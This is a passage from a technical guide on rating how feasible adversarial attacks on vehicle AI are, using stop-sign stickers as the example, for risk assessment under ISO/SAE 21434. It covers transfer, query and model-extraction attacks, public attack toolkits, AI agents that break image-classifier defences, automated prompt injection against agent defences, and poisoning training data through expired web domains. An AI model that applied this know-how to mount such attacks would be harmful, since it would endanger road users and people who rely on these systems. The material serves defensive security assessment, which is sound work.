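HEAVENS, an older risk model for vehicles, also omits elapsed time, on the grounds that it is not a primary factor. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting often encountered the model when assessing companies against ISO/SAE 21434. Their paper, *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, compares its ratings with those of the attack potential approach. They estimated elapsed time as half the sum of the other four factors and compared all 256 combinations of levels. They report that the ratings matched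 for 189 combinations and never differed by more than one level.

The baseline sticker contradicts the second figure. Its four factors other than elapsed time sum to 18, so the paper's formula adds 9 points for time, and the total of 27 rates as very low feasibility. HEAVENS, which scores each factor from 0 to 3, gives the sticker 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. The paper's conversion table rates that as medium, two levels higher. The paper's result therefore gives little support for leaving elapsed time out of a sticker's rating.

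Röttgermann and colleagues also expect different experts to choose different levels for the same attack, and they think no scoring system can solve this problem. They don't expect the standard's three approaches to give matching results either. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) lists the difficulty of rating feasibility realistically and consistently among the limitations met in the first months of applying the standard at a parts supplier. These reports come from experience rather than a controlled comparison, which would have several teams rate the same attack and measure how far their ratings differ. Breier and Hou name such a comparison as future work for their own method.

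Such differences can arise even when raters agree on how an attack works. For the sticker attack, a rater can defend almost any level for the window of opportunity. Anyone can walk up to a public sign at any time, which suggests "unlimited" and a total of 21. If the attacker has to return for several weeks to adjust the pattern, "moderate" is reasonable and the total is 25. A rater who considers access to a stranger's car, rather than to the sign, would choose "difficult", and the total would be 31. The feasibility is low in the first case and very low in the other two.

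### A table for deep learning

ISO/IEC 25959, the planned table for deep-learning image recognition, is meant to reduce this room for interpretation. Its intended uses include face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance. BSI, the British standards body, lists the proposal on its website as *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*.

The main reason is the amount of research. A laboratory that evaluates a product under the Common Criteria must search public sources for possible weaknesses. A search of Google Scholar for 2022 to 2024 found about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title, 613 with "poisoning attacks" and 568 with "deep learning privacy", against 57 with "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. These counts somewhat overstate the difference, because new buffer overflows mostly appear in vulnerability databases. Even so, no laboratory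 can work through thousands of papers in an evaluation that should take a few months. It could set aside attacks that require a higher attack potential than the product has to withstand, but the general table contains no guidance on scoring them. The table's four levels of attack potential also do not match the three assurance levels in the EU's Cybersecurity Act (basic, substantial and high).

The proposal would restate the five factors in terms that researchers already report: black-box or white-box access, GPU time, the number of queries to the model, and how imperceptible the attack is. Access corresponds to knowledge of the target. GPU time could count as elapsed time or as equipment, so the new table will have to keep raters from counting it twice. The number of queries resembles the number of samples, which is part of the window of opportunity factor.

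None of the five factors covers imperceptibility. When ud din and Ahmed rated their stealthy attack and four cruder ones, they ran into this gap, as all five received the maximum risk value of 5. No monitor raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of the samples during the stealthy attack, while each cruder attack triggered at least one monitor on at least 66%. They proposed scaling the risk by the share of samples that the best monitor misses, which left the stealthy attack at 4.91 and reduced the others to between 1.00 and 2.35. For a sticker, a rater would also have to specify who must not notice it, because even a conspicuous one may stay for months on a sign that nobody inspects.

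The proposal assigns different attacks to each assurance level:

| Level | Example product | Attacks to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | image recognition for uncritical personal use | black-box attacks with little or no knowledge of the product; no attacks that require training a model |
| Substantial | a checkout that recognises goods by camera | physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated in the real world; little time on purely digital ones |
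| High | object detection for autonomous driving | white-box attacks with full knowledge of the training data, model and defences; promising digital attacks, adapted to real camera views and lighting |

The stop-sign sticker belongs in the bottom row, where the laboratory assumes that the attacker already has the design data and tests whether the product withstands the attack. In a TARA, needing the same design data adds 7 points to the attack's score and helps lower its feasibility rating to low. A successful white-box test shows that the attack exists, but the rater still has to judge how hard it would be for an outsider to get the design data.

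The latest recorded stage is a completed working draft, listed with the date 25 February 2026 in the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, ISS's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. The project editor's abstract for a talk announced for 1 October 2026, ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), describes a team of eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States who are still developing attack scenarios. The talk also covers language models, AI agents and possible later projects to validate the scores on a model product. A working draft still has to pass committee and public review, so raters cannot rely on the new table for current products.

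### Choosing a scheme

The attack-vector-based approach suits early screening of network paths. Attacks made through the scene should stay unrated at that stage. If a customer insists on a value, "medium" is safer than "very low", because a "very low" rating can end the analysis before anyone has examined the model.

The CVSS-based approach works for flaws in the conventional software around a model, such as the program that decodes camera images. Published vulnerabilities of this kind often come with CVSS metrics, so the rating takes less work and is easy to check.

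For the sticker and other adversarial inputs, the attack potential approach is the best of the three, provided that the team keeps elapsed time as a factor and agrees beforehand what each factor means. For the window of opportunity, the team can rate access to the place where the attacker alters the scene, and note separately the access to a car or camera for preparation. The team should then use this approach to rate every path to the same threat scenario, including the network paths it has already screened, because picking the highest path rating makes sense only if all the ratings use the same scale.

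## Rating knowledge of the target when attackers use substitute models or queries

Of the baseline sticker's 22 points, 7 are for knowledge of the target, specifically the confidential design data of the sign recognition model. If an attacker can make a working sticker without that data, keeping it secret adds no points to the rating.

An attacker without the design data can prepare the sticker on a public model and rely on the attack transferring to the target, query the target and work from its outputs, or extract a copy of the target and run a white-box attack on the copy. Each option lowers the points for knowledge of the target but adds effort that belongs under other factors.

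### Preparing the attack on a public model

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a transfer attack as one that the attacker prepares on a substitute model without querying the target. If the substitute is a public model, the attacker needs only public information, so knowledge of the target scores 0.

Early results on traffic signs favored attackers. In *DARTS* (2018), two kinds of sign built against one academic network fooled a second network in about 97% of cases in drive-by videos, and a third kind did so in 33%. These figures are for only the best-performing sign of each kind. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

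In recent measurements, the success of attacks computed on substitute models depended heavily on the target. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a basic attack computed on four convolutional networks at once fooled those four in over 99% of cases. It fooled four models that use transformers, a different architecture, in 32.2% to 67.5% of cases, depending on the model. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also reports much lower success on some transformers than on convolutional networks.

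Preprocessing can lower the attack's success rate further. The benchmark's basic attack succeeded in 20.6% of cases against DiffPure, which cleans each picture with a generative model before classification, but in 93.8% against NRP, another cleaning method. A rater therefore has to know which method the product uses before giving credit for preprocessing.

Even these rates may be too high. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that the common test with a single substitute model can overestimate transferability, and that success drops substantially under other test protocols. Choosing a good substitute is also partly guesswork. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by robustness and found that a substitute's robustness did not predict how well attacks built on it transferred.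 *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that no transfer method guarantees success on a given target. An attacker who needs a reliable result must therefore try several substitutes and find some way to test the patterns.

### Transfer to commercial cars

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that physical attacks typically need much larger alterations than digital ones, because a printed pattern has to survive the camera's limitations. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on real cars. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide traffic signs and tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. They computed each attack on two public object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, as substitutes for the cars' own systems. One car recognised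 both types of sign and the other three recognised only one each, which left 30 combinations of attack, substitute, sign and car.

The researchers drove each combination three times. The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

Both successes were against one car's stop-sign recognition, where two of the six patterns tested worked. All six failed on the only other car that recognised stop signs, so the average of 2 successes in 12 describes neither car. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. For someone who wants to attack the vulnerable model and can rent one, the low average mainly means more testing, because repeating all six tests to find the patterns that work would take only 18 short drives.

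Wang and colleagues suspect that sign memory is part of the explanation. Three of the four cars remembered a detected sign until they had passed its position, even when the researchers showed it for one second and hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the camera might detect the sign. When the researchers took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks dropped from a published 50% to 90%, approximately, to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. Memory cannot be the full explanation, because the car on which all six stop-sign patterns failed did not have it. Since it hinders even an attacker who has the design data, it does not justify awarding points for knowledge.

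The tests took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, with patterns not adapted to the individual car. An attacker who used the first failures to improve the pattern might do better, but would then be relying on feedback from the target.

### Building the attack from the target's answers

In a query attack, the attacker submits inputs and uses the outputs to improve the next attempt. Some systems return a confidence score for every class, which shows whether a small change has brought the model closer to an error. Others return only the most likely label, so the attacker learns only from changes in the label. A label-only attack usually starts from an altered picture that the model already gets wrong. The attacker moves the picture back towards the original until the label is about to become correct, then searches for a different, smaller alteration that still causes an error.

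Hiding the scores makes the search harder, but less than it used to. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the frequencies in the picture to choose a better starting pattern without using any queries. They tested the method on 200 images and the widely used classifier ResNet-50, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range.

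| Queries allowed per image | Success of the new method | Success of ADBA, the strongest earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 49.5% |
| 500 | 92% | 87.5% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 99% |

On four commercial image-labelling services, the attack needed only about 10 to 20 queries. All these tests used digital images, so they leave out the difficulty of printing a pattern and photographing it from a moving car.

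Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, report much higher query counts, but they used a different target and a different limit on the alteration, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Their label-only attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, succeeded in 30.7% of cases after 10,000 queries. Using two public substitute models to guide the search raised the success rate to 78.8% after 10,000 queries, and from 16.2% to 48.7% after 2,000. A rater should therefore consider an attacker who combines transfer with queries. Xu and colleagues describe systems that reveal only a label as "security-through-obscurity".

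The difficulty of an attack also depends on the attacker's goal. Against another classifier, Inception-v4, the same method without substitutes needed a larger alteration to force a particular wrong label than to cause any error, even though it used 20,000 queries for the first and 10,000 for the second. The sticker attacker has the easier goal, since any output other than "stop sign" will do.

Rate limits and detection can make queries slow or risky. At one query per second, 500 queries take about eight minutes, but with a limit of 100 a day they take five days. Some queries are riskier than others, for instance when a service flags certain kinds of content. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes an earlier attack that limits risky queries by sending about 10 million queries in total for every 1,000 risky ones. At one query per second, 10 million queries take 116 days, which scores 17 points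 for elapsed time in Annex G.

Detecting repeated queries may help less. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a system designed to recognise series of similar queries, detected none of their attacks. A developer who wants credit for a detector should test it against current attacks first.

A car camera has no query service, so for each query the attacker has to put up a printed sign, drive past it and watch the dashboard. If each attempt takes five minutes, 500 queries take about 42 hours and 10,000 take about 35 days without a break. A camera unit taken from a scrapped car and fed pictures on a workbench might process several queries a second. The rater should state which set-up the time estimate assumes.

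### Attacking an extracted copy

An attacker can also use the target's answers to train a copy of it. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues credit Papernot and colleagues with first showing how to use such a copy for evasion (*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, 2025). Unlike a public substitute, the copy imitates the particular target. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the attacker can analyse the copy offline, where the original system's access controls and usage limits no longer apply. A rate limit therefore slows the copying but not the analysis that follows.

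Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers. The papers measure success in three ways:

- Accuracy is how well the copy performs the original task.
- Fidelity is how often the copy and the target give the same answer.
- Transferability is the share of adversarial inputs built on the copy that also fool the target.

Only transferability directly shows that a copy is useful for an evasion attack, so a paper that reports just the accuracy gives the rater little useful information. The largest query budgets in the 47 papers exceed a million queries, but no single query count is typical. Conditions differ so much that only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared with each other.

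The papers also make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Some attackers have pictures from the same source as the target's training data, others use unrelated pictures, and some start with no real pictures. Some attackers also know the target's architecture. An attack described as "black-box" may therefore require training images that a carmaker keeps confidential. The rater should then give 7 points for knowledge, even though the attacker never sees the model's parameters.

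An attacker can also extract a model by measuring the chip that runs it. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), the attacker records the chip's power consumption while it processes known inputs, then works out the model's parameters from these recordings, called traces. The researchers simulated ideal traces without noise. For an eight-layer network, 5,000 or 20,000 traces were enough, depending on how they assumed the chip leaks information. The copy was only approximate, but attacks built on it succeeded as often as white-box attacks and more often than attacks built on an ordinary substitute trained on the same public dataset.

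Larger models were much harder to copy. Extraction of ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the researchers' count, failed even with 200,000 ideal traces. That attempt took about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million traces. For now, a rater has little reason to remove the knowledge points for a large camera model on the basis of power analysis.

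A voltage glitch may be a more practical way to obtain the model. If the car's control unit stores the model unencrypted in the memory that the glitch exposes, the attacker gets an exact copy. Knowledge then scores 0, because the attacker got the information through technical work, which counts under the other factors, and not from the developer. Chip manipulation and machine learning are different fields, so expertise rises to "multiple experts" (8 points). If the read-out and the sticker together take no more than a month, the sum is 4 + 8 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 17, which means medium feasibility. If someone publishes the extracted model, later attackers can skip the read-out.

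### Replacing design data with recorded traffic

Few studies build the same attack with and without confidential information and rate both versions. Ud din and Ahmed, at Ohio State University, did this for the stealthy attack that scored 21 and 8. The two versions differ in how the attacker predicts the car's normal behaviour.

The target is a simulated lane-keeping function, which steers according to the car's measured distance from the lane centre. The attacker without design data first records normal network traffic. From the recording, they fit a statistical model that predicts the next distance from the previous 40 measurements, the steering commands and the car's rate of turn, and they note the usual size of the prediction errors. During the attack, they replace the real measurement with the predicted one plus a small, slowly growing error. The steering corrects for an offset that does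 not exist and moves the car out of its lane. The other attacker does the same but takes the predictions from the manufacturer's model of the car and its filter.

| | With design data | With recorded traffic only |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest departure from the lane reference | 1.25 m | 1.25 m |
| Time outside the lane, out of 9.6 s | 9.20 s | 9.21 s |
| Highest alarm rate of any monitor | 2.2% | 2.4% |
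| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 21, low | 8, high |

The half-lane width was 0.9 m, so both attacks pushed the car out of its lane. The seven monitors included five learned intrusion detectors, and each was set to raise false alarms on 1% of normal samples. The design data made almost no difference to the effect or to the chance of detection, which supports removing the 7 points. The other 6 points were removed because fitting the statistical model is a standard technique that takes a proficient person a week at most.

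The result comes from a simulation of a 380 kg electric vehicle at 20 km/h, averaged over three runs. It also depends on both attackers having access to a point between the sensor and the steering controller where they can alter messages, on a network that does not authenticate those messages. ud din and Ahmed rated this access as moderate. A rater who considers such access difficult to get in a stranger's car would give it 10 points instead of 4, and the attack without design data would then score 14, which is medium.

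In the lane-keeping simulation, the attack worked as well with the recording as with the design data. That attack does not deceive a camera, so its 13-point reduction does not automatically apply to the sticker's rating. When Wang and colleagues used public models instead of the commercial ones, most of their stickers failed.

### The sticker without the design data

If the attacker uses a public substitute, the rating for knowledge of the target falls from 7 points to 0. This lowers the sum from 22 to 15 and raises the feasibility from low to medium. This assumes that one of the attacker's patterns works within the time already allowed. The table, whose values are again illustrative, adds the effort that transferring the attack to the target may require.

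| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the design data (baseline) | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 22 | low |
| Public substitute, tests on a bought car within a month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | medium |
| Public substitute, repeated visits to the junction within a month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | medium |
| Public substitute, two months of tests on a bought car | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 28 | very low |

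Buying a car does not by itself change the score. The attacker can test patterns on a private road with their own stop sign and visit the real junction only once, so the window of opportunity stays "easy". A rater would struggle to justify classing the car as bespoke equipment because of its price, since researchers can rent the cars they need and a used camera unit costs far less. Doing so would add 3 points and bring the total to 18, which is still medium.

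Time has the largest effect on the rating. Two months score 17 points in Annex G but only 7 on the finer scale of ISO/IEC 18045, which would give the last attack in the table a total of 18 and a medium rating. The number of patterns an attacker has to try is uncertain, so the team should calculate the rating with both time values before relying on "very low".

Because the highest path rating counts, a team that rates only the attack with design data would report "low" and miss the easier path through a public model. For this example, "medium" is better unless the team has tried transferred patterns on its own camera and found that they fail. The team should then record which attacks and substitute models it used, because in the tests on commercial cars, attacks that failed with one substitute model succeeded with another.

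### Where to count a query limit

A limit on queries restricts access, so it belongs under window of opportunity. Suppose an online image service returns only labels and allows 100 queries a day, and an expert with standard equipment needs 500 queries to attack it. The expert then needs five days of access, which scores 4 points for window of opportunity and 1 for elapsed time. Expertise adds 6, which brings the total to 11, so the feasibility is high.

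The attacker needs no restricted document, and the rater has already counted the slow access under the window, so the fact that the service reveals little about the model does not justify adding 3 points for knowledge. Adding them would bring the sum to 14 and make the feasibility medium, although the attack is the same. The rater can also count the five days under elapsed time, since that factor covers the duration of the whole attack.

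The same treatment applies to hidden confidence scores. Hiding them increases the number of queries an attack needs, which the rater can account for in the time and access required. Knowledge should score above 0 only if the attack depends on information that the developer restricts, such as the training images or the model's parameters.

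## Rating expertise, time and equipment when attack tools are public

Without the design data, the sticker attack scores 15 points, of which 14 are for expertise, elapsed time and equipment. Public attack software could reduce all three. Feasibility is high at 13 points or below, so lowering any one of the three by a single level changes the attack's rating from medium to high. The rater therefore has to know how much of the attacker's work the software replaces.

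### What the toolkits automate

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free software library that IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, it covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction, and inference attacks on the privacy of the training data. The toolbox's reference documentation, *art.attacks.evasion*, includes several versions of a patch attack, which produces a sticker. The software places a patch in the user's pictures at random angles and sizes and adjusts the patch step by step until the model tends to give the wrong output. One version can also simulate perspective, but this is off by default.

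Foolbox is a smaller library for evasion attacks. The example in PyPI's *Foolbox* takes a few lines of code. The user loads a model, picks an attack and sets a maximum size for the alterations. The program then returns the altered pictures and shows which ones fooled the model.

Some attacks are available ready-made. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides a public collection of patches computed against several models at once. It tests them on 127 models and also tests printed copies. It describes computing a patch as demanding and sensitive to its settings, but an attacker who downloads a finished patch skips that work.

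Neither library changes quickly. As of June 2026, the latest version of ART was 1.20.1, from July 2025, and pepy.tech counted about 27,700 downloads of its package, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, in 30 days, including automated ones. The latest version of Foolbox was 3.3.4, from March 2024, and its developers list PyTorch 1.10.1, released in 2021, among the software they test it with. Slow maintenance gives a product little protection, because an attacker can install the older software too. At most, the attacker needs some extra time to deal with compatibility problems.

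*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes two newer tools for testing language models. Garak scans for about 100 kinds of attack, and PyRIT automates test attacks over several turns of a conversation. The attacker can send the text these tools produce directly to the target, so less work remains than with a patch that still has to be printed. Talluri's own framework combines more than 50 attacks, most of them on other types of model, and uses earlier results to choose the next attack. It also checks for gradient masking, where a model looks robust only because the attack software cannot calculate useful changes to the input. Experts used to choose the next attack and check for masking themselves. The evidence that software can replace them here is still thin, since it comes from one researcher's preprint and a standard set of very small images.

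### What the user still has to do

ART and Foolbox both need a trained model to attack, and neither includes a carmaker's sign recognition model. *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) notes that white-box access is typically unattainable in practice. Even with access, the attacker has to reproduce the model's preprocessing exactly, including how it resizes and normalises pictures, or the calculated changes will be wrong. Using a public substitute model avoids this problem, but the attack may not transfer to the carmaker's model.

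The user also has to notice when the software performs badly. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine neural networks and scored each by how close it came to the smallest successful alterations that any of the attacks had found. On a common set of small pictures, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in ART. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts. In the underlying benchmark, *AttackBench* (2024), the DeepFool attack succeeded in 98.6% of cases after 21 seconds in Foolbox, but in 84.9% after 318 seconds in ART. An attacker who cannot tell a weak implementation from a robust model may give up on a vulnerable product.

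The software covers little of the physical part of the attack. ART's patch settings cover angle, size and perspective, but not printed colours, changing light or motion blur. IBM's *Patch Attack*, a guide to a related library called HEART, lists lighting, the object's orientation, and the wrong size, shape or placement among the reasons physical patches fail. Most of the stickers that Wang and colleagues computed with published methods and public models failed on commercial cars, and someone who only downloads a toolkit is unlikely to do better.

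### The first attacker and the follower

The first attacker has to find a method that later attackers only have to repeat. Smartcard evaluation scores finding and repeating an attack separately, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not, so the rater has to express the difference through the factor levels. How far the levels fall depends on what has become public. The levels below are suggestions for an attack on a camera.

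| What is public | Elapsed time | Expertise | Knowledge and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper without code | little change | expert | no change |
| A general toolkit | less programming, but the same trials on the target | proficient if the toolkit works on a comparable model without changes, otherwise expert | no change |
| Code that works on the same product | days | proficient | knowledge falls to public |
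| A finished pattern that works on the same product | time to print it and put it up | layman | knowledge falls to public and equipment to standard |

The window of opportunity stays the same in every row, because each attacker still has to reach the sign.

Publication lowered the expertise rating for the voltage glitch, but it does not always do so. For the attack with electromagnetic pulses, *Automotive Hardware Attacks* reduces the time rating from several months to a week but keeps the expertise rating at expert. The attacker has to search for the right position and timing again on each target, which would explain why the expertise rating stays the same. The same reasoning applies to a sticker attack if each camera model needs its own pattern.

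Breier and Hou base their ratings on the follower because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, long enough for attack methods to become public. When rating the sticker attack, a team can treat general toolkits as available today. Code for this particular camera may appear during the car's lifetime, and the team should record that this would change the rating.

### Choosing between layman, proficient and expert

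To choose a level, the rater should identify the hardest step of the attack and ask who could complete it using public material.

A "Layman" rating is defensible if the instructions cover every step and no step requires judgement. Printing a file at a stated size and sticking it to a sign meets this condition, provided somebody has already shown the pattern works on the same camera and software version, because a layman cannot repair a pattern that fails.

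"Proficient" fits an attacker who can install a library, connect it to a model it supports, notice when an attack is making no progress, and try another setting or implementation. This rating applies only if the published work covers a similar model with similar defences.

The expertise level remains "expert" if the attacker has to change the method itself, for example because preprocessing in the product blocks the usual calculations, or because the car keeps detected signs in memory and the pattern has to work in every frame. A toolkit's popularity does not affect this rating, because even a widely downloaded toolkit does not help an attacker whose target it does not support.

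### Graphics processors, printers and sensor hardware

Equipment levels depend mainly on how easily an attacker can get the equipment, so a low price alone does not make equipment standard. Breier and Hou rate voltage glitching devices as specialised, even though the cheapest cost tens of dollars. A single graphics processor (GPU) costs more to buy, but it counts as standard because anyone can rent one online within minutes.

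One GPU is often enough for an attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) used one GPU with 16 GB of memory to attack 75 defended image classifiers in *AutoAdvExBench*. A large rented cluster is closer to the networked PCs that Common Criteria classes as specialised equipment.

The rater should score time and equipment for the same way of running the computation, to avoid counting GPU time twice. Suppose an attack needs 2,400 GPU-hours. On one GPU it takes 100 days, which scores 17 for time and 0 for equipment. If the attacker can divide the work among 100 rented GPUs, it takes one day, which scores 0 for time and 4 for equipment. The second option is easier, so it determines the rating. A total of 21 would be wrong because the attack doesn't require both 100 days and 100 GPUs.

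Printing a sticker adds no points if a print shop can do it. An ordinary projector is also standard, but one that is bright enough to work in daylight, or synchronised with the camera, is more likely to be specialised. A device that feeds false signals to a sensor is specialised if the attacker can buy it with some effort, and bespoke if someone has to design and build it for this attack.

The equipment for the sticker attack is standard and scores 0 instead of 4 if the attacker uses a rented GPU, a print shop and test drives in an ordinary car. A score of 4 is still justified if the attacker works on a bench and needs special hardware to feed pictures into a camera unit.

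### AI systems that write attacks

Language-model agents can now do some of the programming that used to require an expert. In a test by Carlini and colleagues, an agent received the code of a defended image classifier and 1,000 pictures, and had to alter the pictures within a fixed limit. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal value. The most successful agent on real research code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of 51 defences (21%). It also broke 13 of 24 defences (54%) that teachers had rewritten as exercises. An agent based on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the real defences, so results on the exercises were a poor guide to performance on real code.

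Most failures occurred before the attack itself. The Claude 3.7 agent got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the form it needed, and made 22 of those suitable for calculating an attack. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that this version lacks. General-purpose coding agents broke no defences. The researchers succeeded only after dividing the task into four steps for the agent, so they supplied some of the expertise. The running cost was low, between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

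These models date from early 2025 or before, so current systems may score above 21%. In a later experiment, agents with access to existing attack code and a scoring script devised new algorithms for attacking language models, a task that ISO/IEC 18045 classifies as expert work. The algorithms outperformed more than 30 published methods (*Claudini*, 2026).

Automation also makes fixed attacks more effective, but not in every case. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten published defences for AI agents with automatically generated prompt injections. Against many of the defences, these succeeded far more often than the fixed attacks in ordinary benchmarks, but some defences that restrict the system around the model held. *APEX* (2026) tried the same tool on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found little improvement over the original attacks, a finding it limits to the combination tested.

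All four experiments measured what software can achieve in digital tests, not how much skill a person needs when working with an AI system. Measuring that would take an experiment in which people of different skill levels attempt the same attack with and without AI assistance. Measurements of how well AI systems break into computer networks are more relevant to attack paths through the car's cellular connection, and would not establish how much skill the sticker attack requires.

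A rater can lower the expertise rating for a step that an AI system has completed in a comparable test, and should cite the test. Computing an adversarial pattern on a public model may qualify, but making the pattern work on a particular car does not yet. The hardest step determines the expertise rating for the whole attack path. A team that suspects the rating is too high could give a proficient engineer the public tools, an AI agent and one month, and see how far the engineer gets.

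Access to a commercial AI system counts as standard equipment. A system that its developer supplies only to selected customers might count as bespoke, because that level includes equipment with controlled distribution.

### The sticker with public tools

The next table applies these levels to attackers who have no design data. Its values are illustrative.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
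|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a general toolkit, one month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | medium |
| Proficient attacker with a general toolkit, two months | 17 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 25 | very low |
| Proficient attacker with code that works on this camera, one week | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | high |
| The same attacker with standard equipment | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | high |
| Layman with a finished pattern that works on this camera, one day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | high |

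Working code for this camera lowers the expertise rating from 6 to 3 and the time rating from 4 to 1, which reduces the sum from 15 to 9. Using standard equipment lowers the sum to 5, but feasibility is already rated high at 9.

A less skilled attacker with only a general toolkit may need more time. The proficient attacker in the second row scores 3 points less for expertise than the expert but 13 more for time. If a rater combined this attacker's expertise with the expert's month, the sum would be 12 and the feasibility high. That rating is correct only if a proficient person can finish within a month. AI assistance makes this assumption more plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on a car.

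"Medium" is a reasonable rating while no code or pattern for this camera is public, but only narrowly, because an expert who already has standard equipment would score 11, which means high feasibility. Breier and Hou's rule for hardware attacks is stricter, because it uses the follower's values until the team has evidence of resistance. It gives the sticker a score of 9, which also means high feasibility. The failures on commercial cars are some evidence for the medium rating, but a team can infer little from them about a camera that nobody has tested. A team without tests of its own should report both values, particularly since the safety impact is severe.

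### Signs of a careless rating

A reviewer can spot many weak ratings from the reasons written next to the points:

- **The elapsed time is the program's run time.** In one of IBM's examples, an attack on 50 pictures ran for 284 seconds on an ordinary processor. Installing the software, finding a suitable model, printing and test drives all come on top. Even getting research code to run can take long. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on defences with public code and could reproduce only 46, and most of the others still did not work after a few hours of effort.
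- **The expertise is "layman" because the tool is free.** The price of a tool is no measure of the skill needed to adapt it.
- **The rater names a toolkit but not the attack, version or target model.** Nobody can then check whether the tool supports the product.
- **The points belong to different attackers.** A typical case is a follower's week combined with a first attacker's laboratory.
- **The reason for a lower expertise level is "AI" alone.** The rater should name the step that an AI system can carry out and the test that demonstrated it.
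- **The rating relies on a success rate from digital pictures.** A sticker also has to survive printing, distance and weather.
- **A failed run with default settings counts as proof of resistance.** The same attack may succeed in another library.

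## Rating training data poisoning and compromised models

The sticker attackers rated so far all attack a finished camera function. In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts while the developer is still training the model, and the developer unknowingly builds the weakness into the product. In the earlier example, the trigger is the yellow square on the stop signs labelled "speed limit" in the training pictures. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present.

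The attacker does not need physical access to a car and may not know which cars will use the model. The attack succeeds only if the developer collects and keeps the poisoned pictures. Someone still has to put a yellow square on a sign to trigger the backdoor, but a layman can do that in a minute, so nearly all the points in the rating come from planting the backdoor.

### Four entry points

The term "poisoning" does not specify the attacker's access. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) treats access to raw data, the training set, its labels and the whole pipeline as separate capabilities, and lists the attacker's knowledge separately from these. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) found data collection and training among the most targeted phases in 89 attack scenarios,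 along with testing and inference. The scenarios include both incidents and published research, so they do not show how often such attacks happen.

| Entry point | Access | Knowledge | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | control of a page or picture that the developer will download | which sources the developer uses, often public | before the next download |
| Purchased or crowd-labelled data | a job or account at the supplier | the labelling instructions and classes | while the supplier prepares the batch |
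| Pretrained model from a public hub | an account on the hub, or a trusted publisher's account | the task the developer will train the model for | before the developer chooses a model |
| Software package in the training pipeline | the right to publish a new version | which packages the pipeline installs | between the release and its removal |

### What web data costs to poison

Publishers distribute many large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the domain behind an address can expire, and that whoever buys it then decides what later downloaders receive. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of the roughly 400 million pictures in the LAION-400M dataset.

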